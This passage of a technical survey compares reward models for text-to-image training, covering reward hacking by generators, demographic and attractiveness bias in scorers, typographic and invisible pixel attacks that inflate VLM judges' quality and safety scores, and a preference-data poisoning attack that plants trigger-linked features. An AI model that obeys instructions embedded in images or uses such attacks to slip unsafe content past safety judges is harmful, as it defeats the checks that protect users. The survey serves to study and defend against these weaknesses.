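The reward model's size accounts for more of the gain than the "yes" probability does. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Seedream 3.0 scored 80.7 with a score head, 81.0 with the "yes" probability for a single image, and 81.6 with a reference image added. Training on written reasons raised the score further, to 83.6. Reference quality also mattered: using the two best of 16 images as references gave 83.6, while using the two worst gave 80.6.

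### What the spread of rewards can show

The human score measures whether the requested things are in the picture. An oversaturated image with a distorted hand can still contain all of them, so the score doesn't test for overoptimization. To check for that, the team measured how much the reward varied over a window of 1,000 training steps. Late in training, the variation nearly vanished with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter reward models but stayed large with the 26-billion-parameter model. The team interprets low variance as a sign that the generator has settled on a few uniform, high-scoring pictures, and high variance as a sign of resistance to reward hacking.

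This evidence is indirect because it describes the scores, not the images. A window of 1,000 steps mixes many prompts, so scores can vary widely because the generator does well on some prompts and badly on others. A small reward model may also give nearly the same probability to images that look quite different to people, in which case its scores would vary little even if the images were as diverse as before.

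The variation also depends on the average. A probability with average m has a standard deviation of at most √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.50 when m is 0.5 but only 0.22 when m is 0.95. A generator that learned to beat its references on nearly every prompt would therefore show shrinking variance even if its pictures were varied and well made. Better tests would compare images of the same prompt made from different starting noise, and have people rate faults as well as prompt match.

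He et al. raise a more general objection to scaling. A larger reward model still learns from a finite set of images, and training can move the generator towards images unlike any in that set. RewardDance's results suggest that a larger model makes fewer mistakes on such images, since it generalised better to other datasets, but they do not show how many exploitable mistakes remain.

### A score that depends on the stage of training

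*HPSv3++* starts from a similar measurement, taken within groups of images made for the same prompt. The standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during training, partly because the images grew more alike. The paper also attributes the drop to HPSv3 becoming less able to tell the images apart, because it had learned from older generators' images and had seen none produced partway through reward training.

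The paper's remedy has two stages. In the first, the team trained the model on HPDv3++, its dataset of about 212,000 Qwen-Image pairs judged for prompt match or for aesthetics. To avoid catastrophic forgetting, the team also computed the gradient g_old on a batch of the older HPDv3 pairs. If the new gradient g_new pointed against it, the team removed the conflicting part:

g = g_new − (g_new · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) × g_old.

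For example, if g_old is (0, 1) and g_new is (3, −2), their dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns along the first direction but keeps what it had learned along the second.

The second stage adds two inputs to the scorer. A small network estimates the generator's capability from the images, and the developer supplies a number between 0 and 1 indicating how far reward training has progressed. The scorer uses both to rescale its internal features before computing the score. The training images for this stage are unlabelled and come from several generators and from different points in reward training.

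With HPSv3++ as the reward, the standard deviation within a group rose from 1.23 to 2.67 during training. But the second stage trains the reward model to produce a wide spread. One term of its loss, −log(1 + s), falls as the group's standard deviation s rises. Another term sets a target for the spread that rises to 1.4 times the first-stage model's value by the end of reward training. With the images fixed, moving only the training-progress input from 0 to 1 increased the spread by 22% to 46%, depending on the generator. This is less than the rise in the actual run, so the images must have contributed as well. But because the loss favors a wider spread, the increase isn't independent proof that the model judges better.

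A wider spread of scores may not affect the generator, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which normally cancels the difference. Only a change in the order of the images or in the relative size of the gaps between their scores affects training.

On 100 prompts, 12 annotators preferred Qwen-Image trained with HPSv3++ to the same generator trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. The second training stage also raised the scorer's accuracy on HPDv3 from 76.5% to 86.7%. One of the losses in that stage ranks images from different generators against each other. This may have taught the scorer to recognise strong generators, which would help on HPDv3 because most of its test pairs compare different generators. That can't fully explain the gain, because accuracy on prompt match also rose from 79.8% to 88.1% on pairs made only by Qwen-Image.

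The same experiments show overoptimization with a VLM reward model. When the team trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv3, its GenEval score rose from 0.870 to 0.893 by step 200 and then fell to 0.825 by step 500, while the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores kept rising. With HPSv3++ as the reward, GenEval reached 0.903 at step 500, but the CLIP score fell from 0.271 to 0.246, compared with 0.263 for HPSv3. With either reward, SDXL's GenEval score ended lower than it started.

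The paper also reports that both scorers become more prone to reward hacking under aggressive training settings, and that the images are harder to tell apart by eye under conservative ones. Qwen-Image, the generator used in the human vote, was trained with the more aggressive settings. Some developers have avoided using HPSv3 as a reward. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that HPSv3 favoured attractive images that did not follow the prompt. It instead used win rates from Gemini 3 Flash, which judged each pair in both orders.

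### Penalising only the doubtful images

He and colleagues leave the scorer as it is and change the KL penalty. The penalty slows training on every image, although it is needed only for images whose score is wrong. Their method, GARDO, looks for these by comparing the training scorer with two others, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each image, it computes the share of the other images in the batch that the image outscores under each scorer, and then

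doubt = share under the training scorer − average share under the other two.

If an image outscores 95% of the batch under the training scorer but only 40% and 50% under the other two, which average 45%, its doubt is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. GARDO applies the penalty to roughly the 10% of images with the most doubt, and He and colleagues found that this was enough to prevent reward hacking. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference generator with a recent copy of the generator being trained, so the penalty does not hold the generator close to its original, weaker state.

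The two extra scorers are small and add little computation, so an old CLIP-based predictor can serve as a check on a newer scorer. The check works only where the scorers' mistakes differ. If all three overrate the same kind of image, they agree and the measured doubt is close to zero.

### Faces and bodies

Scorers share some biases, and the clearest evidence concerns pictures of people. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied a method called ReNO to three fast generators. ReNO uses the scorer's gradient to adjust the random noise from which a picture starts, and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The results therefore show how a scorer's gradient changes pictures, although no generator was trained.

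Optimizing for PickScore made images more sexual. The share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones, and the share of exposed skin also rose more than twice as much for women. In some examples, the subject lost clothing during optimization, though the prompt didn't call for it.

To test changes in race, the researchers started from noise that produced, for example, an Asian doctor for the neutral prompt "a photo of a doctor", then optimized the noise to raise the score for the same prompt. With HPSv2 as the scorer, a classifier afterwards labelled 89.2% of the initially non-White subjects as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for plain CLIP. Subjects who started out White nearly always stayed White. The classifier may make errors, because it compares CLIP vectors with those of photographs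 of people who had stated their race. But minimising the HPSv2 or ImageReward score instead mostly kept non-White subjects non-White, which links the change to the scores.

The scores of existing images follow the same pattern. On sets of pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race and gender, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which asks a question about the image, was not neutral either. It ranked White subjects above Black ones for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

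VLM reward models share a related bias toward attractive faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 40 attributes of 100 face photographs one at a time and measured how each scorer's output changed. The correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for the VLM-based HPSv3, 0.49 for MPS and 0.30 for ImageReward. For plain CLIP and the LAION predictor, which were not trained on preference pairs, attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes.

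Their tests of generation used only CLIP-based scorers, and the effect could override the prompt. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", optimizing the starting noise of the generator PixArt-α for HPSv2.1 raised predicted attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale, and also raised the HPSv2.1 score. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2.1 made the faces it drew younger and more often female. HPSv3's lower correlation suggests a somewhat weaker effect, but nobody has measured it by training a generator.

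Here, unlike with oversaturated colours, the scorers reproduce a preference that people have. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces, and participants tended to place the faces they found more attractive higher, even when the faces were real photographs and the instruction was to judge image quality. The effect was smaller when people were asked about image quality than when they were asked about aesthetic preference. A more accurate model of human preference would learn the same bias, so neither a larger VLM nor more preference pairs of the usual kind would remove it. Mannering and colleagues also corrected existing scores by adding a term that depends on predicted attractiveness. On faces made by Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

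### Adversarial rewards

Mao and colleagues train the scorer along with the generator. Their method, Adv-GRPO, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones. When the generator starts to exploit a flaw in the scorer, the scorer can learn to give those images lower scores, whereas a fixed scorer would keep the flaw throughout training.

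In one version, the scorer is PickScore and the generator in training is Stable Diffusion 3. The team had Qwen-Image make eight reference images per prompt and compared their average score with that of the generator's images. When the generator's average was higher, the team took it as a sign of hacking and fine-tuned the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references above the generator's images. The final PickScore was almost the same as with ordinary Flow-GRPO (22.78 against 22.82), but the expert evaluators preferred this version's images on quality in 70.0% of comparisons. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached 21.84, barely above the original generator's 21.70.

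The other version uses no preference data. It relies on DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from pictures without captions or human labels. This is unrelated to the Grounding DINO detector's role as a reward. DINOv2 stays fixed while a small head is trained on its features to score reference images above 1 and generated images below −1. The head scores the whole image and a random selection of its patches, and the reward weights these scores 0.7 and 0.3. A distorted hand can therefore lower the reward even if the rest of the picture looks right.

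The experts preferred the adversarial version to the original generator on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and to the generator trained on PickScore with Flow-GRPO on quality in 93.5%. It also won more than 70% of comparisons, on both aesthetics and quality, against a generator fine-tuned directly on the reference images without reinforcement learning, so copying a better generator's pictures does not explain the whole gain.

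The references determine what counts as a good picture. With anime pictures as references, the same method turned Stable Diffusion 3 into an anime generator. With images from Qwen-Image, it presumably passes on that generator's tendencies, including any faults the head learns to treat as normal. The head also never receives the prompt. The DINOv2 reward raised the accuracy of text in the images from 0.59 to 0.69, while a reward that checked the text directly raised it to 0.91. A developer who needs a particular skill would therefore have to add a scorer that tests for it.

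## Text in images and adversarial images that mislead scorers

A scorer can overrate a picture even when no generator has been trained against it. Words written in the picture can raise the score, and so can changes to the pixels that are too small for people to notice. Words often raise the score by accident, while invisible changes take deliberate effort. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes who might make such changes, such as a developer who wants a higher place on a public leaderboard or someone who wants an unsafe picture to pass an automatic filter.

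No study cited here attacks both a CLIP-based scorer and a VLM reward model under the same conditions. The closest is a benchmark that tests plain CLIP-type models and general-purpose VLMs on the same photographs. The other experiments each test only one kind of model.

### Why CLIP matches written words to the caption

Many pictures on the web, such as photographs of book covers and shop signs, contain words from their own captions, so in contrastive training CLIP can easily match a picture to its caption by recognising those words. Its image vector therefore mixes what a picture shows with what is written in it. The vector for a photograph of a clock next to a note with the word "taxi" can be closer to the text "taxi" than to "clock".

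Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how written words get into CLIP's image vector. They wrote wrong labels on photographs and trained simple classifiers on each layer's features, some to name the object and others to name the written word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy on the word stayed low at first, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and passed 99% at the last layer in every model they tested. The rise came after a few attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between regions of the picture) that concentrate on areas with writing. Reducing the weight these heads gave to the picture made the model more likely to name the object, and increasing it made the model more likely to name the word.

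### Redacting the text in generated figures

Words copied from the caption can distort an ordinary comparison of generators. In *TikZero*, Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025) compared models that turn a caption into a scientific figure by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical drawing. One baseline, AutomaTikZ v2, receives the caption as text and can copy words from it into the figure. The TikZero model receives the caption only after a small network has converted it into image features, and it copies less. AutomaTikZ v2 had a clearly higher CLIPScore, which they computed with SigLIP instead of CLIP.

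To test whether copying explained the lead, they replaced every letter in the figures with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and recomputed the scores. This turns the labels into gibberish but leaves the drawing unchanged. The table gives CLIPScore multiplied by 100. TikZero+ was trained further and also receives the caption as text.

| Model | Original text | Scrambled text | Share of the score kept |
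|---|---|---|---|
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 51% |
| TikZero, trained with cosine distance | 10.1 | 7.2 | 72% |
| TikZero, trained with squared error | 10.6 | 8.2 | 78% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 42% |

Most of AutomaTikZ v2's lead over the first version of TikZero came from the words in its images. Without them, the lead shrank from 5.7 points to 0.8, and the second version of TikZero moved slightly ahead of AutomaTikZ v2.

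Some of the drop in score was justified, because captions also specify labels. Human-drawn figures kept only 50.8% of their CLIPScore under the same scrambling. People who compared the original figures with their captions also ranked four models in the same order as CLIPScore, with GPT-4o first. But the gap they saw between AutomaTikZ v2 and TikZero was about 40% smaller than the gap in CLIPScore. CLIPScore is therefore most likely to mislead when two generators draw about equally well and one of them copies more of the caption.

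### The SCAM benchmark

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) photographed 1,162 scenes of an everyday object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They made two more versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered and one with the word typed back on by computer. Each model then chose between the name of the object and the word on the note, CLIP-type models by cosine similarity and VLMs by answering a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often some of the models chose the object.

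| Model | Type | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, from OpenAI | CLIP-type | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, from OpenAI | CLIP-type | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP-H, trained on LAION-2B | CLIP-type | 99.2% | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP-type | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion | VLM | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
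| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | VLM | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | VLM | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | VLM | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | VLM | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | VLM | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 points on average, and the typed word by 36. The 12 VLMs in the results lost about 27 points on average to the handwritten word, but GPT-4o lost under 3 and a LLaVA model with an 8-billion-parameter language model lost 59.

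SCAM tests how well models name objects, not how well they score images, but the weakness should carry over to any score that compares CLIP vectors. The standard CLIPScore uses ViT-B/32, the model in the first row. PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS all started from CLIP-H, which lost 36 points when the image included a handwritten note. Preference training may have changed how strongly these scorers respond to writing in an image, but SCAM doesn't test this, nor does it test the VLM inside HPSv3.

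### What predicts robustness

Westerhoff and colleagues compared CLIP-type models that shared one architecture, ViT-B/16, and differed only in their training images. Accuracy with the handwritten word ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. A model trained on a large part of CommonPool, a collection of captioned web images, got 88.7%, while one trained only on images that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches for their captions got 71.2%. The likely reason is that CLIP gives high ratings to images that contain the caption's words, so a CLIP-based filter keeps those images and the next model learns to rely on words too. Filtering training data with CLIPScore may have the same effect.

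Architecture had a smaller effect. When the training data was the same, SigLIP models averaged 75.8% and CLIP models 69.0%. Models with smaller image patches tended to do worse, perhaps because smaller patches make handwriting easier to recognise. The number of parameters had no clear effect on CLIP-type models.

The size of the language model mattered more for VLMs. The LLaVA-1.6 models all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder, the weakest model in the table, yet the 34-billion-parameter version was right 84.9% of the time and the 7-billion version only 58.4%. A good language model can apparently make up for an encoder that confuses words with objects. Size doesn't explain everything, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, was right only 71.0% of the time.

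Westerhoff and colleagues also tried to make a VLM safer by changing its encoder. They trained LLaVA-1.5 with a CLIP-type encoder that had lost 25 points when tested alone, instead of the usual one, which had lost 65. The new model did worse than the original with the handwritten word (45.5% against 54.7%). It also did worse with the writing covered (89.7% against 97.2%), so the encoder may have been a poor fit for the rest of the model. They used one small language model and did not tune the training.

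### Reading a word and obeying it

VLMs can make two mistakes with text in a picture. They can treat the text as evidence about the scene, for example by reporting a clock on a desk when the picture only shows a mug with the word "clock" on it. They can also obey the text as an instruction, for example by giving the rating that a sentence in the picture tells them to give. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reviews research on both.

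CLIP can mistake text in an image for evidence of what the image shows, but it cannot obey that text, since it does not follow instructions and outputs only a vector. A VLM with a score head does not write a reply either, but the same language model processes both the prompt and the text in the image, so an embedded instruction might still shift the score. None of the studies cited here measured this effect.

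The meaning of the text matters much more than its appearance. Lu and colleagues took 600 pictures attacked with inserted text, on which two VLMs answered 57.1% of questions correctly, and changed only that text. Blurring it, rotating it or changing its font and size raised accuracy to 64.6% on average. Replacing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on the original pictures. In another experiment, the text's influence on the answer depended largely on its relevance to the question.

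The two mistakes may also change differently as models improve. Larger VLMs are usually better at recognising text, and in SCAM they were also harder to fool. But Westerhoff and colleagues note that Kimura and colleagues (2024), who studied instructions hidden in pictures, found that models that recognised text better were more susceptible. This makes sense if a model has to recognise an instruction before following it.

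Warnings in the judge's prompt may not help equally against written instructions and false evidence in an image. A rule against following written instructions, like the one in the Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation prompt, does not address false evidence. When Westerhoff and colleagues added a sentence warning VLMs about typographic attacks (misleading text in a picture), the models remained about as easy to fool.

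### Judges under adversarial images

Wang, Pang and colleagues tested 11 ways of using a VLM as a judge. Six, including VQAScore, DSG, TIFA and VIEScore, rated image quality or how well the image matched the prompt, and five rated safety. They ran each method on two open 7-billion-parameter VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. They used 750 DALL-E 3 images from GenAI-Bench for quality and 1,750 unsafe images from two other datasets for safety.

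The researchers altered the images in three ways. They added blur or random noise, made visible edits such as black borders, boxes around objects and a translucent layer of text, and used the VLM's weights to compute pixel changes. The computed changes moved each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255.

Most of the simple alterations barely changed the score or lowered it. Laying the prompt's text over the picture raised VQAScore from 63.0 to 70.9 out of 100 with LLaVA-1.5, but only from 75.4 to 76.0 with the newer Qwen2.5-VL. It changed the other quality judges' scores by about a point or less. MGSIA, the researchers' own method of computing pixel changes, was far more effective.

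| Judge | LLaVA-1.5, original | LLaVA-1.5, altered | Qwen2.5-VL, original | Qwen2.5-VL, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 63.0 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 89.0 |
| DSG | 87.4 | 98.1 | 82.4 | 96.6 |
| TIFA | 84.8 | 94.0 | 87.8 | 96.6 |
| VIEScore | 89.2 | 89.9 | 82.0 | 93.2 |

These gains are much larger than the differences between current generators, which are often about one point of VQAScore on GenAI-Bench. The one small gain, for VIEScore with LLaVA-1.5, is weak evidence of robustness because the judge already gave the original pictures an average of 89.2, and LLaVA's VIEScore ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings in the original VIEScore study.

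Safety scores, where a high score means the judge considers the picture safe, changed even more. On 750 unsafe images, Qwen2.5-VL's average rose from 27.9 to 83.3 with a short instruction to rate safety, and from 11.2 to 54.9 with a detailed policy. LLaVA-1.5 was less affected, with gains of 1 to 25 points across the five safety judges.

The altered pictures also misled some models they had not been made for. Pictures altered for the small Qwen2.5-VL raised the VQAScore computed with the 32-billion-parameter version by 11.4 points. They also raised the safety score given by a version of LLaVA-Reward built on Qwen2.5-VL from 34.8 to 61.7. LLaVA-Reward was the only VLM reward model of the kind this report covers that the study tested, and its training on human labels did not protect it. Anyone can download the VLMs inside most reward models, so an attacker may not need access to the reward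 model itself.

Wang and colleagues conclude that attackers can also compromise proprietary judges, but the evidence for this is much weaker. GPT-5's average scores rose by only 0.2, 0.7 and 0.02 points under three judging prompts. Plain random noise raised Qwen2.5-VL's scores by up to 0.8 points under similar prompts, so the attack may not have caused such small gains. All 11 judges rated one picture at a time. Judges that compare two pictures might behave differently, and they have the separate problem of order bias.

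### Poisoned preference data

An attacker can also corrupt a scorer during training by adding misleading examples to its preference pairs. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BADREWARD* on a reward model made of a small network trained on features from a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14. The clean training data had 13,000 human-labelled examples, and 3% of the pairs in the poisoned version were the attackers'. The aim was to link a word in the prompt to an unrequested feature, so that a generator trained on the reward would, for example, add glasses whenever the prompt mentioned an old person.

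Before training with the poisoned reward model, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew glasses for 9% of such prompts. Afterward, it drew them for 80% to 98%, depending on which generator had made the poisoned pictures. On new prompts that contained the same word, the share rose from 11% to between 34% and 81%. The attack also worked for skin colour and for blood in traffic accidents, though it was less reliable for blood with a second generator, SD Turbo.

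In these runs, the poisoned pictures visibly contained the feature, so a careful reviewer might have noticed the pattern. Duan and colleagues therefore made disguised pictures that look ordinary to people but have nearly the same CLIP vectors as pictures with the feature. With SD Turbo, the success rate fell from 92–100% to 73–83%. The disguised pictures are the most direct evidence here that pixel changes can mislead CLIP's image encoder. The changes were larger than those in the study of VLM judges. Their signal-to-noise ratio was 24 to 28 decibels, while that study's limit of 8 in 255 guarantees at least 30.

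The attackers changed no labels and relied on annotators to prefer the intended picture in each pair, which makes the attack plausible for datasets that accept pictures from outside. The 3% is roughly 400 pairs here. For a dataset as large as HPDv3, it would be about 35,000, though some runs with 1% worked better than runs with 2% or 3%. The study did not test a VLM reward model. These models also learn from preference pairs and may learn the same association, but a disguise computed for CLIP might not work on a different encoder.

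Duan and colleagues suggest screening for images whose CLIP features do not fit their prompts, watching for unusual reward gaps during training, and comparing the reward with one from an independent model, such as a question-answering VLM. They did not test these measures.

### Defences and what they cost

The defences against misleading text in CLIP change either the image encoder or the text input. Hufe and colleagues switch off the attention heads that carry written words into the image vector, which needs no retraining. They ranked the heads by how much attention each gave to writing and switched them off one at a time, stopping before accuracy on ordinary pictures had dropped by a full percentage point. At most about 10% of the heads were switched off. An earlier method, Defense-Prefix, puts a learned token in front of the class name. The table compares both methods on CLIP ViT-L. The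 first three tests use photographs with misleading words, and the last three use ordinary photographs.

| Test | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food-101 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

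Both defences help a lot on attacked pictures and lose at most 3.4 points on ordinary ones, but CLIP still gets many attacked pictures wrong. In tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6 with 34 billion parameters scored 81.5% on RTA-100 without any defence.

Dyslexify should suit PickScore and HPSv2 because they use the single image vector it protects, although Hufe and colleagues tested it only on classification. It may do less for MPS, which also uses the features of separate patches. Hufe and colleagues doubt that it will protect VLMs for the same reason. The table also omits the most important drawback for an image scorer, which is that a scorer that ignores writing can't reward a generator for putting the right words on a sign when the prompt asks for them.

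For VLMs, Lu and colleagues edit the picture instead of the model. QuISE works in four steps:

1. The VLM picks out any text in the picture that might affect its answer to the question.
2. QuISE replaces that text with words unrelated to the question and the picture, and does this twice with different words.
3. The VLM answers the question for both edited pictures.
4. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original picture.

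Across four VLMs and 8,558 attacked pictures, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused and made 0.5% to 1.1% of correct answers wrong. On the same pictures, Defense-Prefix corrected 39.3% of the errors of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and made 3.2% of its correct answers wrong. Because the underlying models differ, these results do not show which defence is better.

QuISE would need changes before it could protect a question-based scorer. Suppose the prompt asks for a sign with the word "OPEN", the picture has one, and the scorer asks "Does the sign say OPEN?" QuISE replaces the word with a different one in each of two copies of the picture, so the answer for both should be "no". Because the answers agree, QuISE would accept them and mark a correct picture as wrong. Its safeguard works better for open-ended questions, such as "What does the sign say?", because the two copies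 then get different answers.

Neither kind of text defence addresses invisible pixel changes. Wang, Pang and colleagues tested four treatments for these, using Qwen2.5-VL with VQAScore. The original pictures averaged 75.4 and the altered ones 89.0. JPEG compression lowered the altered pictures' average only to 87.1, and blurring only to 84.9. Random cropping lowered it to 79.9. Cleaning the pictures with a diffusion model lowered it to 79.3, removing about 70% of the false gain.

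Attackers who expect a treatment can prepare for it. When the researchers computed the changes to account for compression, blur and cropping, the averages after treatment rose to 91.5, 90.1 and 87.8. They did not run this test for diffusion cleaning, so its better result may not hold against such attackers. The treatments can also lower the scores of unaltered pictures. In a separate test, blur lowered their average VQAScore from 75.4 to 67.4, a larger change than the false gain it removed from the altered ones.

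## Cost, speed, repeatability and actual use

A mid-priced proprietary judge costs several hundred times as much per score as a CLIP-based scorer. The cost per score of an open VLM reward model is between the two, much closer to that of the CLIP-based scorer.

### The price of a thousand scores

*DiT-Reward* timed HPSv3 on a single NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell graphics card. Scoring one 512 by 512 pixel image at a time took 89 milliseconds per image and at most 16.0 GB of memory, so a thousand images would take about a minute and a half. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of judges for very long videos, prices an H200, a faster data-centre card, at $4 an hour. At that rate, a thousand HPSv3 scores would cost about 10 cents, and scoring images in batches would probably cost less.

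PickScore is built on CLIP-H, which has just under a billion parameters, about a seventh as many as HPSv3. Its weights take up about 2 GB at two bytes per parameter. If the time per image is proportional to the number of parameters, PickScore needs about 13 milliseconds per image, which is a rough estimate.

The price of using a proprietary judge depends on the number of tokens. Suppose each request contains 1,000 tokens for the image, about what Qwen3-VL uses for a 1,024-pixel square, and 500 for the prompt and instructions, and the judge replies with 200 tokens.

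| | CLIP-based scorer | Open VLM reward model | Proprietary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | PickScore | HPSv3 | GPT-6 Sol |
| Parameters | About 1 billion | 7 billion | Not published |
| Memory | About 2 GB for the weights | 16.0 GB at peak | None for the developer |
| Images per second | About 80 on one card (estimate) | 11 on one card | Depends on the provider's rate limits |
| Price per thousand images | About 1 cent | About 10 cents | About $5 |

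Prices vary widely between judges. The GPT-6 rates below come from OpenAI. The Gemini rates come from *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) by Morph, a software vendor that checked them against Google's page in October.

| Judge | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Thousand images, short reply | Thousand images, plus 1,000 tokens of reasoning each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
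| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 | $75.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from December 1 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $1.88 | $5.63 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.75 |

Providers bill hidden reasoning as output, so adding 1,000 reasoning tokens per judgment triples the price in every row. The number of tokens per picture also differs between services. Google halves its prices for batched requests, and OpenAI does the same for GPT-6 Astra. Batches can take hours, which is fine for a benchmark but too slow for rewards during training.

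Running a VLM locally can cost more than paying for a hosted one. In *PlaylistEval*, one pass over 630 pairs cost $24.61 in GPU time with Qwen-3.5-9B and $9.11 in fees with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The same pass cost $82.21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1.69 with the small open model Gemma-4-E4B.

### One training run

*DiT-Reward* also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO, using 384 images per update, and tested it up to update 1,080. If every update uses new images, the scorer rates 384 × 1,080 = 414,720 images. The table uses the prices above and assumes the judges give short replies.

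| Scorer | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 1.5 | $6 |
| HPSv3 | 10.3 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | | $104 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | | $778 |
| GPT-6 Sol | | $2,074 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | $10,368 |

These figures are for one rating per image, and comparing every pair in groups of 16 would take 7.5 times as many requests. Generating the images and updating the generator takes far more compute than scoring with PickScore or HPSv3. Bhatnagar cites an estimate by the owner of the Flow-GRPO code that the GenEval training run took about 2,000 A800 GPU-hours. HPSv3's 10 hours are negligible next to that, even though the run used a smaller generator. At $4 an hour, 2,000 GPU-hours cost $8,000. Scoring with GPT-6 Sol would add about a quarter to that, and scoring with GPT-6 Astra would more than double it.

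Measured training times agree with this for scorers that return a number directly. For the UnifiedReward-Flex paper, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 32 H200 cards and timed each step with five rewards. The last column of the table is the extra seconds per step multiplied by 32 cards and 1,000 steps.

| Reward | Seconds per step | Extra GPU-hours per 1,000 steps, compared with PickScore |
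|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 102 | |
| HPSv3 | 103 | 9 |
| UnifiedReward | 109 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 124 | 196 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 143 | 364 |

Moving from CLIP to a VLM with a score head added 1% to the time per training step, while long written reasoning added 22% to 40%. The slowest rewards also gave the largest gains on UniGenBench, so a developer who wants a model to follow prompts closely would probably accept the longer training time. Video takes longer to generate, so the scorer accounts for a smaller share of the total time. Training Wan2.1 took 285 seconds per step with VideoAlign and 336 with UnifiedReward-Flex, 18% more.

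Reward backpropagation is the exception, because of the extra memory that Liu and colleagues measured for HPSv3.

### Choosing images and testing generators

A scorer that runs locally adds little to the cost of best-of-n selection. Bhatnagar needed 1.75 seconds on an A100 to generate an image and 0.04 seconds to score it with an 8-billion-parameter VLM that answered one yes-or-no question. Generating and scoring 16 images took 28.7 seconds, which is about 3 cents of GPU time at $4 an hour. Having GPT-6 Sol rate the same 16 images would cost 8 cents, more than twice as much as generating them.

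Reinforcement learning avoids this extra compute on every prompt but requires a training run first. Bhatnagar calculates that a run of 2,000 GPU-hours uses less compute than best-of-16 once the developer has served about 267,000 prompts. With a more recent training method that needs about 90 H100 GPU-hours, the break-even point is about 36,000 prompts.

Testing a generator takes fewer scores than training one. *DiT-Reward* compared two generators at 18 points in training, using 2,048 prompts at each point, so each judge had 73,728 images to score. Scoring them at GPT-6 Sol's rates would cost about $370. A developer can often afford a proprietary judge for the final test but not for the training reward.

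### Small and distilled scorers

A smaller model keeps much of a large judge's accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained UnifiedReward-Flex in four sizes on evaluations that GPT-5.2 wrote, a form of distillation. The table gives preference accuracy on the two public tests, alongside the older scorers from the same paper.

| Scorer | GenAI Arena | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.0% | 57.6% |
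| HPSv3 | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, 2 billion | 70.3% | 64.6% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, 4 billion | 72.1% | 68.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, 8 billion | 73.4% | 69.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, 32 billion | 74.8% | 69.9% |

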